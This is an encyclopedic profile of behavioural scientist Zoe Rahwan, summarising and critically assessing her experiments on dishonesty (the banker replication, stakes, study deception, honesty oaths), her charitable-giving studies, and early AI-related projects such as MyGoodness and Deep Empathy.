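# Zoe Rahwan: research on honesty, charitable giving and delegation to AI

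## From economic policy to research on honesty

Zoe Rahwan is a behavioural scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. She studies when people cheat and how they give to charity, mostly through experiments with real money at stake. Since 2022 she has also studied how delegating tasks to artificial intelligence (AI) affects people's honesty. Two of her papers appeared in the journal *Nature*. The first, from 2019, repeated a well-known experiment on dishonesty among bankers and did not find the original effect. The second, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), found that people cheat more when they can give a machine a vague goal and leave the method to it. According to Rahwan's short report for the Max Planck Society, *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (2025), the project included 13 experiments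 and more than 8,000 participants.

### Australia and Dubai

Rahwan came to research late, after working as an economist until 2015. She completed an honours degree in economics at the University of Melbourne in 2001. The CV on her older staff page at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development lists her jobs from 2002. She was a senior analyst at the Reserve Bank of Australia, the country's central bank, from 2002 to 2004, and later in 2004 an economist at the Treasury Corporation of Victoria, which manages the state's borrowing. She then worked in Dubai as a researcher in the government's Department of Economic Development (2005–2006) and as senior manager for economic research at Emirates NBD, a large Middle Eastern bank (2006–2008). From 2008 to 2015 she ran economic research in the policy unit of the Dubai Financial Services Authority, which regulates the Dubai International Financial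 Centre.

According to the biography printed with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Rahwan has 15 years of policy-making experience. The figure is slightly high, since her posts ran from 2002 to 2015 and included two years at a commercial bank.

### The return to study

In 2014, while still at the regulator, Rahwan began a master's degree in behavioural science at the London School of Economics (LSE). In the acknowledgements of her doctoral thesis, *Dishonesty* (2022), she thanks the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, whose online course "A Beginner's Guide to Irrational Behavior" inspired her "to return to studies after many years in industry" and sparked her interest in honesty. She also thanks three former bosses at the regulator, Peter Casey, Peter Smith and Ian Johnston, who pushed her to refine her opinions and supported her studies in London.

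Her master's supervisor, Barbara Fasolo, became a regular co-author, and another LSE lecturer, Jeroen Nieboer, guided the design of her first experiment. Rahwan stayed at the LSE as a research associate from 2015 to 2018. From 2017 to 2019 she was also a visiting research fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, in the group of the psychologist Jennifer Lerner, whom she credits with making her aware of the role of emotions in decisions. She joined the Max Planck Institute as a research scientist in 2019 and defended her doctoral thesis in psychology at Berlin's Humboldt University on 25 April 2022. The thesis brings together ten experiments in three projects, two of which had already appeared in journals, in 2018 and 2019.

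Her first career also gave her access to bankers, which most experimenters lack. Bankers are hard to recruit, especially for a study of honesty, and a large project that repeated social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* had left out the banker experiment for that reason. Rahwan told Dolan (2020), in *Banking culture may not necessarily have a corrosive effect on honesty*, that her years in finance had helped her to reach bankers and regulators. For her master's thesis alone, she tested 148 bankers and 67 financial regulators in the Middle East, where she had been working. Even so, most of the banks she approached for her research turned her down.

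She works in Berlin at the institute's Center for Adaptive Rationality. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig directs the Center and has been a director of the institute since 2012, according to the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Dr. Ralph Hertwig*. His research areas, listed in Behavioral Scientist's *Ralph Hertwig*, include "bounded" rationality, which is decision making with limited time, knowledge and computing power, and "ecological" rationality, the idea that a simple rule can work well if it suits the setting. *Simple heuristics in a complex social world* (Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2013) describes research at the Center showing that rules of thumb and a few good pieces of information can be enough even in complicated social situations.

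The Center's other topics are closer to ordinary life. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Research Highlights* includes deliberate ignorance, the choice not to know something, as when people decline to read the files that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept on them. It also includes "boosting", which means strengthening people's own ability to decide. Rahwan's current staff page at the institute lists deliberate ignorance among her interests. Honesty was also a familiar subject there. Hertwig had co-written a 2019 review that pooled 565 experiments on dishonesty, and Rahwan credits him with pushing her to run the last project in her thesis. The institute also houses a Center for Humans and Machines, whose director, according to the institute's *Spotlight 2026* (2026), is Iyad Rahwan, her husband and later co-author.

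### Three tasks for measuring honesty

The economist Urs Fischbacher, who co-invented the die-roll task, was one of the reviewers of Rahwan's thesis. Most of her thesis experiments used coin flips, but she used a die in one of them and again in her work on AI. In the die-roll task, people roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report. For *Lies in Disguise* (2008), Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran the task with students in Zurich between 2004 and 2007. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs (a franc was then worth about 80 US cents), and a report of 6 earned nothing. To make the privacy believable, the experimenters stayed out of the room and invited people to roll several times to check that the die was fair. Only the first roll counted, and nobody could tell afterwards from the die on the desk what it had been.

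A single report therefore can't show whether someone lied, because a student who reports a five may have rolled one. But a fair die shows each number about one time in six, so 600 honest people will report roughly 100 fives, and 200 fives would mean that many of them had lied. A six pays nothing, and nobody lies to earn nothing, so the people who report a six are honest. Since honest people roll a six only one time in six, multiplying the share of sixes by six gives an estimate of the share of people who are honest. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that 39% of people new to the task were honest. About 20% lied to claim the top payment, and many others lied but claimed less.

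The coin-flip task works the same way. The experimenter announces which side wins, and the participant flips a coin unobserved and reports the result, usually ten times. Honest people win half their flips on average. With only ten flips, luck can easily hide cheating or be mistaken for it. An honest person will get seven or more wins about 17% of the time, and will win all ten once in 1,024 attempts. Over 600 flips, luck largely evens out, and an honest group will win between 46% and 54% of them about 95 times in 100.

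The experiment that Rahwan later repeated provides a worked example. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, gave this task to bank employees, who could earn up to $200 from ten flips. Those whom the researchers had first reminded of their jobs reported 58.2% wins. Out of every 100 flips, about 50 should have been wins and 50 losses. The group reported 58.2 wins, so 8.2 of the 50 losses had turned into wins on the way to the report, and 8.2 divided by 50 is about 16%. (The sum assumes that luck was average and that nobody reported a win as a loss.)

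This 16% is a share of losing flips, not of people. If about 16% of the bankers had claimed ten wins out of ten and everyone else had told the truth, the average would have been 58.2%. It would have been almost the same if four bankers in five had each added a single win. In its summary of the experiment, the University of Zurich warns against generalizing from the average to all bankers, since some participants probably cheated while others did not.

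The tax evasion game offers a more familiar temptation. People earn money by doing a small job, then declare their income and pay tax on what they declare. At a tax rate of 35%, someone who has earned a dollar keeps 65 cents by declaring all of it, 82.5 cents by declaring half and the whole dollar by declaring nothing. The experimenters record the earnings, so they can see how much each person cheated. *How often do you cheat?* classes coin flips and die rolls as group-level measures, but Köbis and colleagues showed the die on a computer screen, which let them check every report against the actual roll. They note that people tend to be more honest in this version, presumably because they feel more observed.

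In her interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan called the die-roll task a reliable predictor of fare-dodging, skipping work and deceptive selling. Köbis and colleagues cite similar findings and add that behaviour in the tax game matches real tax compliance well. In the best-known test, *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2018) gave honesty tasks to public transport passengers and found that dishonesty in the tasks correlated with dishonesty in the field. But fare dodgers who had just been fined behaved more honestly in the tasks than other fare dodgers, which suggests that the tasks reflect recent experience as well as character. Another comparison of laboratory and field behaviour found only a weak correlation with die-roll reports. "Reliable" is therefore probably too strong for a single person's score, but a moderate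 correlation is much less of a problem when comparing groups, which is how Rahwan mostly uses the tasks.

### The internal cost of lying

The older economic account of cheating goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime. In this model, a person cheats whenever the gain from breaking a rule is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. In a private die roll the chance of detection is zero, so under the model everyone would claim the top payment, but most people in Zurich did not.

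Rahwan contrasts this model with newer ones that add a term, *c*, for the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. A person then cheats only if *g* is larger than *p* × *F* + *c*, and may stay honest even when detection is impossible. In the 2008 version by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely, people take what they can while still thinking of themselves as moral, which would explain why so many cheat a little. A 2018 model by Uri Gneezy, Agne Kajackaite and Joel Sobel splits *c* into three parts, which depend on how far the report is from the truth, how much money the lie brings in, and how likely others are to take the statement for a lie. They found the last part to be the most important.

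Her own data fit the newer models better. Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, offered online workers up to 50 cents for coin flips or a die roll. Someone who always lied would have given up none of the money, and someone honest would have given up half on average. Participants gave up 42% in the coin version and 31% in the die version, so they cheated, but took well under the maximum. In the die version, they also overestimated how much others would cheat.

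An internal cost can explain almost any result if it may take any size, so the newer models need tests they could fail. One test is to vary the size of the reward. If *c* were a fixed amount, a large enough prize would outweigh it and cheating would rise steeply. But when Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the payments, the pattern of lying stayed much the same. The simplest way to explain this within the model is to assume that the cost rises with the gain, because a lie for more money feels like a worse lie.

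It is less clear whether people care more about how they see themselves or how others see them. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran a version in which students took their coins out of an envelope and dropped the sealed remainder into a box, so that no one could ever learn what any of them had claimed. Lying rose only slightly, so most of these students' restraint must have come from how they saw themselves. That is hard to reconcile with Gneezy and his colleagues' finding that appearing honest matters most, and Rahwan notes that rewards sometimes increase cheating when observation is made as difficult as possible. Both motives may well matter, to degrees that depend on the setting. Köbis and colleagues later built on this possibility, reasoning that if people are uncomfortable having to spell out a lie, a machine that needs only a hint should make cheating easier.

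## Experiments on when people cheat

Five of the ten experiments in Rahwan's thesis repeat the 2014 experiment on bankers, which other researchers had published. The other five grew largely out of her difficulties in repeating it exactly. She had to change the size of the reward and what she told participants about the study, and she wanted to know whether either change could have altered the result.

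### The banker study

Cohn and colleagues started from the idea that people have several identities, such as gender, religion and profession, and follow the norms of whichever one is on their mind. They asked roughly half of 128 bank employees about their work, with questions such as "Why did you decide to become a bank employee?", and the others about their leisure. Everyone then did the coin-flip task. The employees primed with their profession reported 58.2% wins and the others 51.6%, which is too close to half to show cheating. Priming did not make 133 people in other professions less honest. The result suggested that something in the culture of banking was corrupting otherwise honest people. The study came out six years after the financial crisis, and newspapers reported it widely.

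In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment with 1,282 people in five groups. The bankers came from a medium-sized commercial bank in the Middle East (148 people) and a large one in the Asia Pacific region (620). The comparison groups were 242 employees in other jobs in the same Asia Pacific country and staff from two financial regulators, 67 in the Middle East and 205 in Europe. Each reported win was worth about $14, but participants were paid only if they reported more wins than another participant drawn at random and then won a draw with a one-in-five chance. Claiming ten wins was therefore worth at most about $28 on average.

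The table gives the share of flips that each group reported as wins.

| Group | People | Asked about work | Asked about leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers, 2014 study | 128 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| Bankers, Asia Pacific | 620 | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| Bankers, Middle East | 148 | 56.9% | 54.9% |
| Other professions, 2014 study | 133 | 55.8% | 59.8% |
| Other professions, Asia Pacific | 242 | 58.5% | 54.8% |
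| Regulators, Middle East | 67 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| Regulators, Europe | 205 | 52.2% | 52.6% |

In both new banks, the primed group reported slightly more wins, but the gaps were one and two percentage points, compared with 6.6 in 2014. Neither was statistically significant. The widest gap in the new data was among Asia Pacific employees who did not work in banking, and that was not significant either.

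A null result means little if the priming failed, so the team checked the priming with word puzzles that had both banking and ordinary solutions. Primed staff found more of the banking words at the Asia Pacific bank but not in the Middle East, possibly because the puzzles suited investment bankers elsewhere. Staff in the Middle East often solved the "broker" puzzle as "cooker", a local word for a stove, and only two of the 71 primed bankers wrote "stock", while 47 wrote "clock". The evidence for a null result therefore comes mainly from the Asia Pacific bank.

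Rahwan and colleagues also tested whether the 2014 experiment had been large enough. They drew 10,000 random samples of various sizes from the original data and counted how often each size gave a significant result. About 68% of the samples of 128 people did. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which would have taken about 170 bankers. With 620 people, 99% of the samples gave a significant result, so the team would almost certainly have seen an effect in the Asia Pacific bank if priming had worked as strongly there as in the original one. They then drew samples from their own data and found a gap as large as the original in 0.01% of the Asia Pacific samples and 5.36% of the Middle Eastern ones.

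These figures are evidence against a large effect, but a small one could easily have gone undetected. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a difference of one percentage point would take around 7,000 bankers. When the team pooled all 976 bankers from both papers, priming had a statistically significant but very small effect. Without the 2014 data, the effect was not significant (P = 0.082, where researchers conventionally require less than 0.05).

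The team found no evidence that thinking about work made bankers cheat more. But in the Asia Pacific bank, both the primed and the unprimed group reported more wins than honest people would have, so the headline on the institute's press release, *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), is more flattering than the data.

### The dispute over who took part

Rahwan approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal objected in print that banks confident of their culture had selected themselves into the study. Rahwan and her co-authors had made the same point in their paper, quoting a lawyer who had helped with recruitment and said firms feared "the survey might identify weaknesses in their culture". In her thesis, Rahwan calls this self-selection "an insurmountable threat to replication". Participation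 within the banks was also selective, with only about 16% of staff in the Asia Pacific and 6% in the Middle East completing the survey.

The objection is serious, but it does not fit the numbers perfectly. If the two banks were unusually honest, their unprimed staff should have cheated less than the unprimed bankers of 2014, but they reported slightly more wins. Selection could still matter if employees at a bank with a sound culture can think about their work without becoming less honest. The data cannot distinguish that possibility from a fluke in the original result.

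In *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, the economist Jason Collins calls the 2014 result "just noise". He argues that anyone who believes priming made bankers cheat more must also believe that bankers normally cheat less than other people, since the unprimed bankers reported 51.6% wins and the unprimed members of other professions 59.8%. Rahwan and colleagues instead suggest that honest people may have gone into banking in the country of the original study, which would have left more room for the job to make them less honest.

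They could not test this in the original country, because the original researchers were legally barred from naming it. Their best evidence for a real difference between countries is what people expect of bankers. In 2014, people expected bankers to cheat more than doctors and about as much as prison inmates. In the Asia Pacific country, 242 people guessed that bankers would report 63% wins, inmates 62%, doctors 60% and the general population 60%, and none of the differences was significant. This evidence is weak, because the first guesses came from men visiting a municipal office and the second from a panel balanced by age and sex, and because guesses about bankers don't show how bankers behave.

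Priming made just as little difference to the Asia Pacific bankers who had not heard of research using a similar survey, so the 30% who said they had are unlikely to explain the result. The paper also leaves open the simplest explanation, that the 2014 effect held only for that sample at that time.

Rahwan's views on replication come largely from this experience. In the thesis she notes that some influential findings on honesty had failed to replicate and that others rested on fabricated data. She argues that researchers should, where they can, test a sensitive finding in other places before publishing it, because after publication the institutions with the most to hide will decline to take part. Keeping earlier results from prospective partners would also reduce the problem, but she recognizes that this raises an ethical dilemma. She does not want regulators to force banks to take the coin-flip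 test, because banks that know the test could game it. She would prefer new methods, such as sending "mystery shoppers" to pose as customers, or handing in apparently lost wallets to see whether staff return them.

She thanks her colleagues Jonathan Schulz and Moshe Hoffman for seeing value in "a collection of null results" and encouraging her to publish it. *Nature* received the paper in September 2016 and accepted it almost three years later.

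### Rewards for charity and higher stakes

The regulators would not let their staff profit personally from cheating, so Rahwan paid the staff's winnings to charities linked to their organisations. That made them harder to compare with bankers, who played for shopping vouchers. To find out whether this difference mattered, she compared two groups among 1,179 employees of the large Asia Pacific bank: 620 who could win something for themselves and 559 who could win only for a charity. Nobody could gain credit for generosity, because the donations were not in the winners' names and the winners never learned of them.

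The older economic account of cheating predicts that people will cheat less when the money goes to charity than when they keep it. The theory that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking well of themselves predicts they will cheat more, because a lie for charity is easier to excuse. The bankers reported winning 53.4% of the time when the money was for themselves and 51.7% when it was for charity, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.073). Barbara Fasolo, a co-author, said in the press release that this challenged the stereotype of greedy bankers.

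The results do not rule out a difference, though. Assuming average luck, bankers playing for themselves reported about 7% of their losing flips as wins, and those playing for charity about 3%. When so few people cheat, even a sample this size cannot show whether this gap is real. If it is, the charitable rewards may partly explain why the regulators looked so honest.

The other change was the size of the reward, $14 a flip where Cohn and colleagues had paid $20. Rahwan tested a far wider range with Oliver Hauser, Ewa Kochanowska and Fasolo in *High stakes: a little more cheating, a lot less charity* (2018). They recruited 2,015 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and offered them a top prize of $0.10, $0.50, $5 or $50 for ten coin flips. Afterwards the workers rated how moral they felt and decided whether to give any of their winnings to charity.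 The next day 1,413 of them rated their moral feelings again.

Cheating barely moved. As the prize grew 500-fold, reported wins rose by less than 5%, a small but statistically significant increase. That made it very unlikely that a few dollars' difference in the reward explained the banker result. (The $50 was also a lottery prize, so the real stakes were lower than they look.)

Cheating may not rise with the prize because lying for more money feels worse. If so, people who cheated for $50 should have felt worse than people who cheated for ten cents, but Rahwan found no such difference. People who reported more wins did feel less moral, whatever the prize. The explanation could still hold if those who would have felt worst about a $50 lie didn't tell it, and so weren't among the cheaters.

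Donations changed more. About the same proportion of people donated at every prize level, but they gave a smaller share of their winnings as the prize rose. This may have nothing to do with honesty, since someone who thinks a dollar is a decent donation will give a much smaller share of $50 than of $5. More tellingly, only in the $50 group were people who felt more moral after the coin flips less likely to donate. Rahwan interprets this as moral licensing, in which people who have passed up a large dishonest gain can keep their money with a clear conscience.

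Based on this finding, she advises organisations to remove temptations where they can instead of relying on staff to resist them, and to space out high-stakes decisions so that staff do not use one good deed to excuse the next lapse. The evidence for this advice is thin, because the correlation appeared in only one of four groups. It also may not be causal, since the experimenters assigned the prizes at random but did not randomise the moral feelings.

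Rahwan classes the 169 people who reported a perfect ten, 8% of the sample, as maximal cheaters. Luck alone would give about two people in 2,015 that score. The maximal cheaters considered themselves less prone to guilt than others did, and they felt no worse on the day. A day later, they were the only group whose moral feelings had dropped significantly. Rahwan suggests that warning such people how they will probably feel might deter them. She describes the analysis as exploratory and the effect as small. Because 30% of the participants did not come back, the analysis may also be missing the people who felt worst, or least.

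### Misleading people about a study's purpose

Cohn and colleagues had told the bankers in their study that it was about "life and satisfaction". The LSE ethics committee and the participating institutions would not let Rahwan do the same, so she described hers as a study of "norms and attitudes of professionals", which was true but did not mention honesty.

Researchers disagree sharply about such deception. Psychologists generally tolerate it because they expect people who know what an experiment measures to behave differently. Economists fear that it teaches participants to distrust experimenters' instructions, and some economics journals refuse to review papers that use it. Hardly anyone had tested how giving participants a false purpose affects their behaviour since the 1970s.

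The LSE committee gave special permission for deception in the first of two experiments, in July 2017. Rahwan randomly gave 925 Mechanical Turk workers one of three descriptions of the same coin-flip task, which paid five cents a win. Workers who read that it was about life and satisfaction reported an average of 5.84 wins out of ten, and those who read that it was about norms and attitudes reported 5.99. The difference was not significant, which removes one more explanation for the banker result, at least if bankers respond as these workers did.

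A third group was told truthfully that the study was about honesty and still cheated, reporting 5.64 wins. They cheated significantly less than the group given the vague description, but Rahwan regards the gap as trivial because it came to about a third of a coin flip, or less than two cents. The gap looks larger relative to the amount of cheating, since the group told the truth misreported about 13% of their losing flips and the group given the vague description about 20%.

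The gap did not reappear in the second experiment, which used the die-roll task. It added an implausible purpose, and some participants read that the study was about "Juggling Clowns". They were more suspicious than the others, but no more or less honest. Inattention does not explain this, because about 70% of participants could name the purpose they had read when Rahwan paid them for a correct answer. People who said other researchers had deceived them before also behaved no differently in the task, though they spent nearly twice as long reading the final explanation of the study.

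These results only partly reassure economists. A false purpose is one of eight kinds of deception that researchers distinguish, and Mechanical Turk workers may be unusually hard to surprise because many have taken part in a lot of studies. The participants were also less comfortable with false purposes than their behaviour suggests. Although 78% said researchers on the site should be free to use them, they expected only 54% of their fellow workers to agree. Rahwan concludes that deception may be best as a last resort.

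### Honesty oaths

Rahwan's own experiments mostly found things that do not change how much people cheat. With 41 co-authors, she also worked on a much larger study of whether honesty oaths reduce cheating. Many professions use such oaths, including bankers in the Netherlands, but failed replications and cases of research fraud had cast doubt on whether they work. Janis Zickfeld of Aarhus University led the project, and Rahwan contributed to the methods, the figures and the revision of the text. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, and the final version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* (2025).

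The researchers proposed 98 ideas for oaths, chose 20 by vote, and added a plain promise to give honest information. Then 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played a tax evasion game, which Köbis and colleagues later adapted for their work on AI. Players earned their money by sorting odd and even numbers, and the 35% tax went to the Red Cross. They declared an average of 82.3% of their income without an oath and 86.2% with one.

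Ten of the 21 oaths raised the declared share by a statistically significant amount, between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath named the specific act. People promised to be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task", and the proportion who cheated fell from 31.3% to 18.5%. The second most effective oath acknowledged that the study forbade misreporting. Oaths that appealed to trust, empathy, honour or good character had little effect, and the one about earning the trust of fellow citizens raised the declared share by only half a percentage point.

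This is surprising if people stay honest to protect their self-image, since an appeal to character should then work especially well. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that appeals to character and trust may work better in public, because anonymous players have nobody to impress. They also think clear wording leaves less room for excuses. Someone who has promised in general terms to be honest can still treat reporting a low figure as part of the game, but that is harder after promising to report the figure correctly.

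Making people retype the best oath instead of ticking a box raised its effect from 5.0 to 12.6 points. Across all the oaths combined, however, retyping made almost no difference. Oaths worked slightly better when people took them just before declaring their income than at the start of the game.

The evidence for any particular wording is weaker than the ranking suggests. None of the 20 oaths did significantly better than the plain promise once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The best result among 21 is also usually partly due to luck, and adjusting for that lowered it from 8.5 points to 7.4. The researchers' own forecasts of which oaths would do best were barely better than chance.

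IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) recommends specific oaths for employees who report information that is difficult to check. But in the experiment, the average player earned 49 pence and could save about 17 pence by declaring nothing, so the results show little about how well an oath would work when people owe a real tax bill.

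## Charitable giving and the first projects with AI researchers

In Rahwan's honesty experiments, the prize for some of the bankers was a donation to charity, and online workers could donate their winnings. She has also studied charitable giving directly, first through an online game about whom people would rather help and later through experiments on whether institutions should take money from people who have behaved badly. The game is her earliest dated project with a group of AI researchers.

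### MyGoodness

Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad launched the game MyGoodness in December 2017 at the MIT Media Lab, where Iyad Rahwan led the Scalable Cooperation research group. The Media Lab's credits for the game list Zoe Rahwan and Erez Yoeli, her co-author on the banker study, as "other contributors". Her staff page at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development describes the game as a site for researching obstacles to "effective altruism", the idea that people should give where their money does the most good.

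Each player spends an imaginary $1,000 in ten choices of $100 each. In one choice, shown in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a player in western Europe can either take $98 or pay for nutritious meals for ten boys in eastern Europe. Another, described in MIT News' *MyGoodness*, is between meals for ten children in North America and clean water for 25 people in northern Africa.

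The game varies the number of people a gift would help, their age, sex and region, the kind of aid, and the charity that provides it. The money may go to the player, a relative or strangers, and some recipients are named. Sometimes the game hides part of the information, and players can click to reveal it or decide without it, which lets the researchers study deliberate ignorance. At the end, players see a summary of their "goodness" and how it compares with other people's.

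In its 2023 report, the institute counted over 3 million decisions by more than 280,000 people. Awad, Yoeli, Iyad Rahwan and Zoe Rahwan released their results as a preprint in 2024. The latest version of *Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions worldwide* covers 2.7 million decisions by 257,000 people in 203 countries and territories. These numbers may be lower partly because unfinished games were dropped. René Bekkers, who studies charitable giving, noticed that the data file held only complete games while reviewing the paper for a journal in June 2026 (*PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions*).

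The main finding is that the number of people helped mattered a great deal. On average, helping at least three strangers outweighed the strongest preference for keeping the money, and helping at least six outweighed the strongest preference for giving it to a relative. In the choice above, people would therefore usually choose the ten boys over the $98. These results held across cultures.

The players also tended to favour younger recipients and recipients with names. The preference for named recipients is well known as the "identifiable victim effect", in which people give more readily to a particular person than to an anonymous one. But naming the recipient made players less generous in 26% of the conditions, mostly those with older recipients. Some reversals would occur by chance across so many conditions, but chance alone would not concentrate them among older recipients. Testing the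 effect with a single photograph of a child would not have revealed this pattern.

It is much less certain that people are as generous as the game suggests. Hardly any of the choices involved real money. Two players could each win $1,000, paid out according to their choices, but Bekkers notes that this applied only to the 941 games played in the first three weeks. The prizes averaged about $2 a game over that period. He recommends comparing these games with the later ones, since people may be more generous with imaginary money. Even with imaginary money, players strongly preferred keeping it to saving one stranger's life.

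The players were also an unusual group. Many came from the Moral Machine, an earlier game from the same laboratory about whose lives a self-driving car should save. According to Bekkers, roughly 8% of the 2.3 million Moral Machine players continued to MyGoodness, which would be about 184,000 people, or most of the sample. These players had just been thinking about saving lives and were probably more interested in charity than those who didn't continue. Among the quarter of players who answered a survey, half were under 24.

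The game's purpose makes this worse. Iyad Rahwan told MIT News that "saving the greatest number of lives is the right thing to do" and that the team wanted to promote this idea. The Life You Can Save, a charity founded by the philosopher Peter Singer to promote effective giving, helped design the game. People who chose to play a game about making the most of their generosity may well have guessed which answers would earn a good score.

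Bekkers also points out that the comparison between relatives and strangers mixes closeness with need, because a player's relatives are usually better off than the people a charity helps. In the game, helping more people also costs nothing extra. The results are therefore better evidence of which considerations persuaded players than of what people will do with their own money.

### Tainted money

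In *When tainted money should fund public goods* (2023), Rahwan and Christina Leuker, a colleague at the Center for Adaptive Rationality, tested whether the number of people helped might also persuade people to overlook where a donation comes from. Their participants were members of the American public and professional fundraisers. They drew on earlier research showing that people dislike money connected with wrongdoing but can overcome this if the offer is large enough. Even one-year-olds prefer one cookie from a "good" puppet to two from an "evil" one.

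The study was partly a response to the scandal over donations MIT accepted from the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who had been convicted of a sex crime. Vox's *How charities should handle the next Jeffrey Epstein* (2026) names the MIT Media Lab among the recipients. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had argued that institutions should accept money made through harmful behaviour only anonymously, if at all, so that donors can't use their gifts to improve their reputations. Rahwan and Leuker wanted to know whether other people shared such intuitions.

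Each participant read about one potential donor and rated whether an institution should accept the gift, on a six-point scale from "definitely reject" to "definitely accept". In December 2019, 2,019 members of the public judged an innocent donor or one of several convicted criminals. In October 2020, another 2,566 judged either a convicted fraudster or the head of a company that some people admired and others criticised over racism, data privacy or the environment. The gift in this second experiment was either $100 or $100,000. Both experiments varied whether the gift would be public and whether it would go to a university, a museum or a charity.

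In March 2021, 694 members of the Association of Fundraising Professionals answered nearly the same questions as the second group, but about their own workplaces. The table shows how many people would accept the money.

| Donor | Public | Fundraisers |
|---|---|---|
| Has done "nothing but good" | 98% | not asked |
| Convicted of sexual assault, money not from the crime | 36% | not asked |
| Convicted of investment fraud, money not from the crime | 52% | not asked |
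| Convicted of investment fraud, money from the crime | 18% | not asked |
| Convicted of hiding a product's health risks, money from the crime | 22% | not asked |
| Convicted of investment fraud, source of money not stated | 52% | 37% |
| Heads of criticised companies, all three kinds | 84% | 80% |
| Heads of companies criticised over racism | 74% | 63% |

For both groups, a criminal conviction made the most difference to whether a donation was acceptable. Rahwan and Leuker report in the paper's supplement that 98% found gifts from innocent donors acceptable, which confirms that people had no general objection to large gifts. When the donor was a criminal, the source of the money mattered more than the type of crime. About half the public found a fraudster's honestly earned money acceptable, but fewer than one in five said the same of the proceeds of the fraud.

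Unlike the criminals' descriptions, the company heads' descriptions also mentioned that some people thought the company did good, so Rahwan and Leuker ran a follow-up with 600 people that evened out these details. Participants still preferred the company heads. Both groups were warier of large gifts from firms partly owned by foreign governments, especially governments that critics accused of human rights abuses.

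Fundraisers and the public disagreed most about the size of gifts. Fundraisers accepted 67% of the $100 gifts but 50% of the $100,000 ones, and only 25% of the large gifts from criminals. The public slightly preferred large gifts and accepted about half (49%) of those from criminals. Rahwan and Leuker had thought fundraisers might be more willing than the public to accept gifts, because their institutions need the money. They suggest that fundraisers may better understand how much a scandal can harm an institution and its staff, but also that this caution may be depriving institutions of useful donations.

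Gender may explain some of the gap. About three quarters of the fundraisers were women, compared with about half of the public sample, and in the public sample men were more willing to accept donations. It may also be easier to take a risk on behalf of an imaginary museum than with one's own employer. The fundraisers seemed to answer honestly. Rahwan and Leuker offered them a chance to win a donation to a charity of their choice for correctly guessing how many of ten peers would accept the gift, and their guesses closely matched their own judgements.

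Lessig's remedy, anonymity, made gifts only slightly more acceptable, and among the fundraisers even this effect disappeared in some analyses. People who rejected a gift reported more anger and disgust. Rahwan and Leuker take this as a sign that emotion guides these judgements more than a weighing of consequences does. But participants rated their feelings after deciding, so some may have described feelings that fitted their answer.

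Rahwan and Leuker conclude that neither group was willing to trade morality for a larger sum. The test was rather mild, since $100,000 is small compared with the gifts that cause public controversy, and they leave open whether a much larger gift would change people's minds. They advise institutions to be careful about gifts from convicted criminals, to look into the source of the money, and not to rely on anonymity. They also advise universities to be stricter than charities, because the public held universities to a slightly higher standard.

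In a separate survey of 52 fundraisers, half had encountered a tainted donor, and only 35% worked somewhere with a policy for such cases. Four of the 18 policies ruled out gifts from criminals. Vox repeated the 50% figure in 2026 as a finding about fundraisers in general, but with a sample this small, the margin of error runs from 36% to 64%.

### Deep Empathy and the turn to AI

MyGoodness was a game about people, although the laboratory that made it studied AI. Deep Empathy, another 2017 project of the Scalable Cooperation group, used AI directly. Co.Design's *MIT trained an AI to tug at your heartstrings (and purse strings)* describes Zoe Rahwan, then at the LSE, as a research associate who "worked on the project", and her staff page lists it among the research tools she developed. Her exact role is unclear.

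The group worked with UNICEF's innovation office. They used neural style transfer, which keeps the content of one picture but gives it the style of another, to apply the look of Syrian neighbourhoods after years of war to photographs of cities such as Boston, London and Paris. The resulting images showed ruined buildings under an ashen sky. Rahwan told Co.Design that biases limit people's care for those who are different from them and numb them to large numbers of deaths. She hoped the project would enable "empathy to be scaled in an unprecedented manner".

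According to MIT Media Lab's *Deep Empathy*, the group tested the images in an experiment with 3,000 participants. Nick Obradovich, a research scientist at the lab, told Co.Design that the images raised as many donations as real photographs of Syrian cities and produced about the same empathy. This suggests that artificial pictures can stand in for real ones. It does not support the idea that a disaster moves people more when it seems to strike somewhere familiar, because then the pictures of Boston should have done better than the photographs. Pinar Yanardag, another member of the group, said that beating real images was not the main goal, since people get used to real images.

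The group also asked visitors to its website to choose which of two photographs made them feel more empathy. By the time of the Co.Design article, people from 90 countries had labelled 10,000 images. The group planned to train an algorithm to help charities pick the pictures most likely to bring in donations. The same tool could also serve less worthy causes, and Iyad Rahwan's project page, *Deep Empathy (2017)*, raises the question of AI's power to manipulate people's emotions.

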